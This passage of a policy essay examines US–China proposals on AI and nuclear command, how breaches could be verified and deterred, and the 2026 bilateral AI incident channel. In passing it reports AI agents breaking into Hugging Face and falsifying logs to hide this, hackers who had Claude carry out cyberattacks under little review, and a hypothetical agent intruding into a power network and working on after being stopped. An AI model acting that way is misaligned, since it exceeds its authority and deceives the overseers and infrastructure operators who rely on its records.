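Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

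An earlier set of essays from the same dialogue, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, contains a stricter version. In it Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests that each country promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems at all. These rules differ a great deal in what a victim would have to find out:

| Rule | Attack it would still allow | What the victim must establish |
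|---|---|---|
| Only a human may start an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command (Sisson and Jiang, in slightly different forms) | One that a person ordered | Who attacked, that AI was involved, and that no person gave the order |
| No use of AI against nuclear command (Kahl) | One by human hackers without AI | Who attacked, and that AI was involved |
| No cyberattack on nuclear command by any means | None | Who attacked |

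The last rule is probably the hardest to agree on, though it is the simplest to check. In a war over Taiwan, each side would want to disable the other's conventional forces, which may depend on some of the same satellites and communications links that carry nuclear orders. In a separate policy brief, Jiang (2026) examines how AI adds to this mixing of military systems. Governments also want to spy on each other's nuclear forces, and an intruder who is only reading messages may look exactly like one preparing to block them. A ban on "interference" would therefore leave the two sides arguing about the intruder's intent.

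The human-control rule could also make an AI malfunction more dangerous. If each government believed that the other never let AI start a nuclear strike or major cyberattack, it would assume that any intrusion was deliberate, even one caused by a malfunction. Jiang's hotline would help if the country responsible quickly admitted the malfunction.

The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as human control. One commander might approve each intrusion, while another gives an AI system a list of networks and reads its report days later, and both could claim to be in control. Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control." Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the dialogue's experts produced two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, which suggests that a shared definition will be hard to write. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese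 participant, warns in the earlier essays that people nominally supervising a system often do little more than approve what it proposes. The GTG-1002 hackers would have passed most tests of human control, although they only briefly reviewed Claude's work.

Sisson also asked how governments should decide which dangers to deal with first. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee or, as Sun would, begin with the systems closest to use while watching for surprises. On that basis, AI-enabled cyberattacks deserve attention before automated nuclear launch, because attackers are already carrying them out.

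Official diplomacy has moved more slowly. Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks during Xi's visit, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. China's summary of the meeting affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". This is broader than the Lima sentence but much vaguer, since it names no weapon or decision. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also from Brookings, argues that it is unreasonable to expect the next phase of the official talks to produce agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations.

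### Restraint between exposed countries

Yang and Zhang, writing in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, are more hopeful about limiting attacks on infrastructure. They argue that even the country with the best AI will remain exposed, because AI is getting better at finding software flaws and attacking a network is much easier than defending one. In their view, both the United States and China would gain if neither used AI to attack the other's financial networks, communications or power grids.

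A country may not be able to tell a deliberate attack from an accident. Repeated dealings could encourage restraint, but this uncertainty could provoke retaliation or let an attacker pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Suppose each of two countries has a one-in-five chance each year that its AI systems will accidentally break into the other's infrastructure. The chance of a year without an accident on either side is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and the chance of five such years in a row is about 11 per cent. An arrangement that ended with the first intrusion would probably not last long. If each country forgave one intrusion a year, the arrangement could survive most accidents, but a deliberate attacker could attack once a year without retaliation.

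Exposure is also a stronger reason for restraint in peacetime than in war. A government that expects to fight soon may want access to its opponent's power grid, as the Volt Typhoon hackers appeared to, and may think it can bear the retaliation. Yang and Zhang's rule is most likely to prevent attacks that would have brought little benefit anyway. The rule would still be worth having if such an attack might start a war.

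### Deeks's prediction

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, the law professor Deeks (2023) expects global agreement on acceptable uses of AI in national security to be very difficult without an international crisis. She thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control is deeply flawed and that AI will follow the path of hostile cyber operations, on which the UN has agreed only voluntary norms. She predicts that governments will put less effort into binding law, and that small groups of like-minded states will develop their own systems that reflect their values and use espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution against rivals who misuse theirs.

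The Lima statement came 20 months later and is a partial exception, since two rivals agreed to it without a crisis. But it isn't binding, and it concerns a use of AI that neither wanted. Most of what has happened since supports Deeks's view. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, even though the Chinese delegate called for weapons to remain under human control at all times.

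Like-minded states have also found the nuclear question awkward. The United States included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions in its February 2023 draft declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the version that dozens of countries endorsed. A government can avoid this problem by setting its own rules first. Plummer's *Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (2025) proposes that the United States do this for AI used in conflicts short of war, before other countries' practices become norms. The rules would prohibit large-scale deception and election interference, for example, and restrict uses such as predicting an adversary's wartime decisions.

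The measures Deeks lists fit cyberattacks better than nuclear command. Prosecutors can charge hackers, though they rarely bring them to trial, and the Treasury can freeze a company's assets. Neither measure can do much about another country's nuclear command software. Espionage could reveal how that software works, but covert action to sabotage a rival's nuclear command network would be reckless, because the expert proposals aim to prevent such sabotage.

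### Can a rule deter if nobody can verify it?

In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, how much promises of human control over nuclear weapons mean when any use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify. Kahl explains that part of the difficulty is that the same AI software can run in civilian and military networks, and a drone or satellite that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. To check, inspectors would have to see enough of the system to learn its weaknesses. Secrecy makes the problem worse even inside one country. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a book by Deeks on what happens when governments keep secret a technology that is already hard to understand.

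If nobody can detect a breach, p is zero, and so are the expected punishment and the expected loss of reputation. A government then has only its own interests as a reason to comply. Suppose it values automatic nuclear launch at 20 because it would guarantee retaliation, but sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that the system will start a war by mistake. If it rates the harm of that war at 100,000, the expected harm is 100, and it will keep humans in control whether or not it has signed anything. If it then begins to fear a surprise attack on its leaders, and the value of automatic launch rises to 150, the benefit exceeds the expected harm. An unverifiable promise would give it no further reason to keep humans in control.

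Verification need not be perfect to change this. Suppose a discovered breach always does reputational damage of 100 and has an even chance of also bringing a penalty of 300. The violator then loses 250 on average from each discovery. The rule has to add an expected loss of more than 50 to deter a breach, so the chance of discovery must be over 20 per cent. Combined evidence from spies, defectors, military exercises and purchasing records might make discovery that likely, but it might also come far too late, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

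The threat of reputational damage deters governments from breaking a norm only if they can avoid that damage by complying. China Daily (2026) reported that in March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, answering a question about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, called for all relevant weapons to remain under human control. The United States may well deserve criticism over those operations, but China did not need evidence of a breach to criticise it. If a government will face such accusations whatever it does, it gains less by complying.

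A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons can still affect decisions at home. Congress wrote into law in December 2024 that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An American officer who thinks a new system breaks that law can cite it, and members of Congress can ask for a classified briefing. China has no comparable outside check, so Americans have more reason to trust their own government to keep the promise than to trust Xi's.

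Cyberattacks are easier to deal with because the victim can usually see the damage. Suppose an attack on a power grid is worth 100 to the attacker, the victim has an 80 per cent chance of identifying the country responsible, and there is an even chance that the victim then imposes a penalty of 300. The expected penalty is 120, which is enough to deter the attack. If the rule forbids only attacks that no human ordered, the victim must also prove that nobody gave the order. If the chance of proving this is 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 12.

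The two governments would therefore do better to name the targets and hold each country responsible for any attack its AI systems make on them, whoever or whatever started it. A country that promptly reported a malfunction and paid for the damage could still get a lighter penalty, without letting anyone inspect its software.

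## The US–China channel for AI incidents

A government can report a malfunction promptly only if it knows whom to tell. On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working or published rules for using it.

### From Mythos to Washington

The Trump administration at first had little interest in discussing AI with China. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue Biden's dialogue, but that its view was "far more laissez-faire". This changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks of 2024, said Mythos had impressed many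 Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Mythos had not attacked anyone, but officials in both countries worried about what such a model could do to banks, hospitals and government databases.

Shortly before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted to use the summit to start a conversation about an AI channel. The official could not yet say how formal it would be. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks, because they thought the winner of the AI race would take everything. In Beijing the presidents agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" and to meet again in Washington in the autumn, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They agreed on the AI channel only at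 that second meeting.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed a channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported. The American side wanted each country to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump sounded less keen. Before Xi arrived, he posted that AI would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

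### Two versions of the agreement

The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They promise a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and, separately, a channel for incidents, but they differ in a few details:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
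| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said the United States and China had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Trump prefers his term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He means AI in general, not superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The Chinese wording is safer because, under Trump's term, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary agent was not super intelligence.

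China's separate account of the presidents' meeting also said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", as War on the Rocks noted. This statement comes closest to a norm against misuse, but it does not define misuse or specify how either country would respond to it. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

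### What happened in November

In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the two countries were still developing the channel, which would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). He also expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release.

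Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised exchange probably referred to this meeting, in which case it took place. But neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods.

The two sides described the outcome differently. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In Shenzhen he had already said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

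Bessent's account was more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would forbid a ship's defences from automatically firing at an incoming missile, but the second probably would not. No written statement from the talks contains either rule, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account does not mention any limit on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The Lima statement covers much less, but it is better evidence of an agreement because both governments put it in writing.

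Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his Shenzhen speech. The channel is compatible with that position because it needs no international regulator and places no limits on companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump felt free to approve the talks because he is confident the United States is ahead. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

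Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new chip controls. China cannot legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but Chinese companies have rented them in overseas data centres. The new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China threatened countermeasures but did not cancel the meeting.

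Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (enikos.gr's *G20*). The United States has made AI one of its three priorities for the summit, alongside deregulation and affordable energy, but as a technology to promote (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20*, 2026). Neither government appears to have said it will launch the incident channel there. The two presidents will also have urgent trade business, since their tariff truce expires on 10 January.

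### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

Several experts told VOA what kinds of incidents might trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected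 behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She wants both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

If the Medicare breach had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's test and Sisson's but not Chan's, because the breach did little harm. Triolo's test is the most useful for preventing a crisis, since a warning helps most before damage occurs. It would produce more notices, but probably not too many. If a quarter of the more than 100 organizations that OpenAI has notified had been in China, a small office could probably have handled the notices.

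A government is very unlikely to use the channel to report deliberate attacks by its own hackers, so for such attacks the channel would mostly carry complaints from victims. It might still carry useful warnings about criminals or terrorists whom neither government controls.

The governments also have not said who will answer messages on the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it as part of trade talks, but neither is in charge of cyber defence. Triolo expects each side to need technical staff, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. These staff would need a way to reach senior officials at night and the authority to send a first notice without waiting for every ministry to approve it.

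Triolo thinks both countries first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The United States has no such national rule. California requires developers to report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. By that deadline, China might have spent two weeks investigating the incident as an American attack.

Finally, the two sides have not defined what each must share. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A company will not want to reveal how its model works, and a power operator will not want to reveal its weaknesses. Both could start by sharing the time of the incident, the systems involved and the steps they took to stop it.

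### An American agent in a Chinese power network

The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, has asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an agent inside its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Suppose it happens at two o'clock on a winter morning in China, or one in the afternoon the day before in Washington. Engineers at a provincial power operator find an intruder copying diagrams of their network. The first eight hours might go like this:

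| Hours after discovery | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone using rented American servers is inside the network | Nothing |
| 3 | The intruder works at machine speed and has not changed any controls | Nothing, although an AI company has noticed odd traffic from one of its test agents |
| 6 | The intruder had a second way in, which could be preparation for sabotage | The company has stopped the agent and told the government |
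| 8 | Washington has sent a notice | No American agency admits any role in the intrusion |

A channel between the governments would make little difference for the first six hours, because only the company could have told Washington anything. Officials might then want to ask the intelligence agencies whether any of them was involved before issuing a denial. That check could take longer than two hours, so officials should send the first notice without waiting for it.

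The notice could say that an AI system run by a named American company had probably entered the operator's network, and that the company had stopped it. It could also say when the intrusion began and which addresses the system used. It should name an engineer the Chinese side could call and give a time for the next message. It should leave out reassurances that nobody has checked. If Washington had to correct one in the middle of a crisis, as OpenAI did over the Medicare credentials, Beijing would doubt the rest of the notice.

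Beijing would have good reason to be suspicious anyway. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance that an AI agent's intrusion was deliberate at 50 per cent. Suppose they also expect Washington to volunteer a notice in 60 per cent of accidents, since companies sometimes miss what their agents do, and in only 5 per cent of deliberate operations, as a cover story. A notice should then lower their estimate to about 8 per cent, while silence should raise it to about 70 per cent.

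An explanation that comes only after a complaint is much weaker evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would often give the same one. If Washington would claim an accident in 90 per cent of genuine accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate operations, the claim would lower the estimated probability that an incident was deliberate only from 70 to 61 per cent. So once a channel exists, an innocent government that is slow to use it looks more suspicious than it would have without one.

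The best evidence of an accident would again be the agent's records, which would show how it found the network and where else it went. An agent that was researching electricity prices and also broke into a Brazilian university would look much less like a weapon. Washington could send a list of the agent's commands before Beijing revealed its own records. If the list matched those records, Beijing could be fairly confident that the American records were genuine, though not that the agent's task was innocent.

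Other discoveries would make the claim hard to believe, for example that the agent had changed the settings that protect transformers, that it had kept working after Washington said it had stopped, or that the company had a contract with the Pentagon. Investigators would normally also treat an attempt to hide the intrusion as a sign of guilt, but this is less reliable with AI agents. VOA mentions that the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to conceal their activity, although nobody had ordered the attack.

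The notice could also expose real spying. Chinese engineers would search the rest of the network, and if they found an American intelligence operation there, Beijing would probably stop believing the intrusion was an accident. American spy agencies might therefore oppose sending the notice. China's intelligence agencies would face the same problem if a Chinese AI agent strayed into an American power company, since Chinese hackers have hidden in such networks before.

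### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had crisis lines for decades, including a direct telephone link between their presidents since 1998, but China has often declined to use them when relations were at their worst. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. The United States said the bombing was an accident caused by outdated maps, but many people in China still do not believe this.

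On 1 April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with its crew of 24. In the first hours American officials struggled to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. China held the crew for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, but did not accept blame for the collision. An AI channel could similarly let a government express regret for an intrusion before anyone has settled who was at fault.

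The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but China's defence ministry refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The link worked, but Beijing did not want to appear to accept the shootdown.

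Chinese officials have also raised a more general objection, that rules for safer encounters encourage the United States to keep sending ships and aircraft close to China. They could make the same argument about AI, since a country that readily forgives accidents may give foreign companies less reason to prevent them.

Some calls have gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, after intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that none was coming. Unlike Austin, Milley was offering reassurance, and China did not have to respond in public to an American use of force.

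Military talks have recently become more regular. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, and progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

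An AI channel would be more reliable if a notice did not need a reply. A leader who refuses a telephone call learns nothing from it, whereas officials can read a written message even if their government publicly ignores it. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up centres for exchanging such notices and, according to War on the Rocks, extended their role to cyber crises in 2013. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the institute, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. Regular notices about minor incidents would help form that habit and show whether anyone was reading them.

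### Reassurance without a threat

According to War on the Rocks, this confidence-building measure has no provisions for enforcement or verification and does not require either country to slow its AI development. The channel therefore can't deter an attack by itself. A government planning to black out a rival's cities would not change its mind just because the rival could send it messages.

The channel can still support deterrence by making mistaken retaliation less likely. In the earlier example, deterrence failed because a state that complied still saw a one-in-ten chance of being punished. Holding back therefore reduced its expected punishment by only 78, less than the 100 it could gain by not complying. If a channel reduced the chance of mistaken punishment to one in fifty, the expected punishment for a state that complied would fall from 30 to 6. Holding back would then reduce its expected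 punishment by 102, just enough for deterrence to work without a harsher threat.

A government can also use such a line to deliver a threat. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used the line to Moscow to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. A private warning is less humiliating than a public one, so the other side may find it easier to back down. But if the channel carried mostly accusations, officials might stop using it to admit mistakes. It would therefore be better to separate Sisson's two categories, with engineers exchanging notices of accidents and diplomats dealing with attacks.

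War on the Rocks also suggests that confidence-building measures can give early warning when a rival departs from behaviour both sides have come to expect. For example, if China had reported every stray AI agent for two years and then said nothing about one in an American dam's control system, Washington would have reason to worry. This works only after a fairly long record of honest notices, and the two countries have not yet exchanged any.

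Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. But relations could easily become too poor to sustain it. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks, including those on safety at sea, and did not agree to resume them until November 2023. The AI channel began in trade talks, and the new chip controls or the end of the tariff truce could give China a similar reason to suspend it. The two governments could reduce this risk by moving the channel out of the trade talks and promising to keep sending notices during other disputes.
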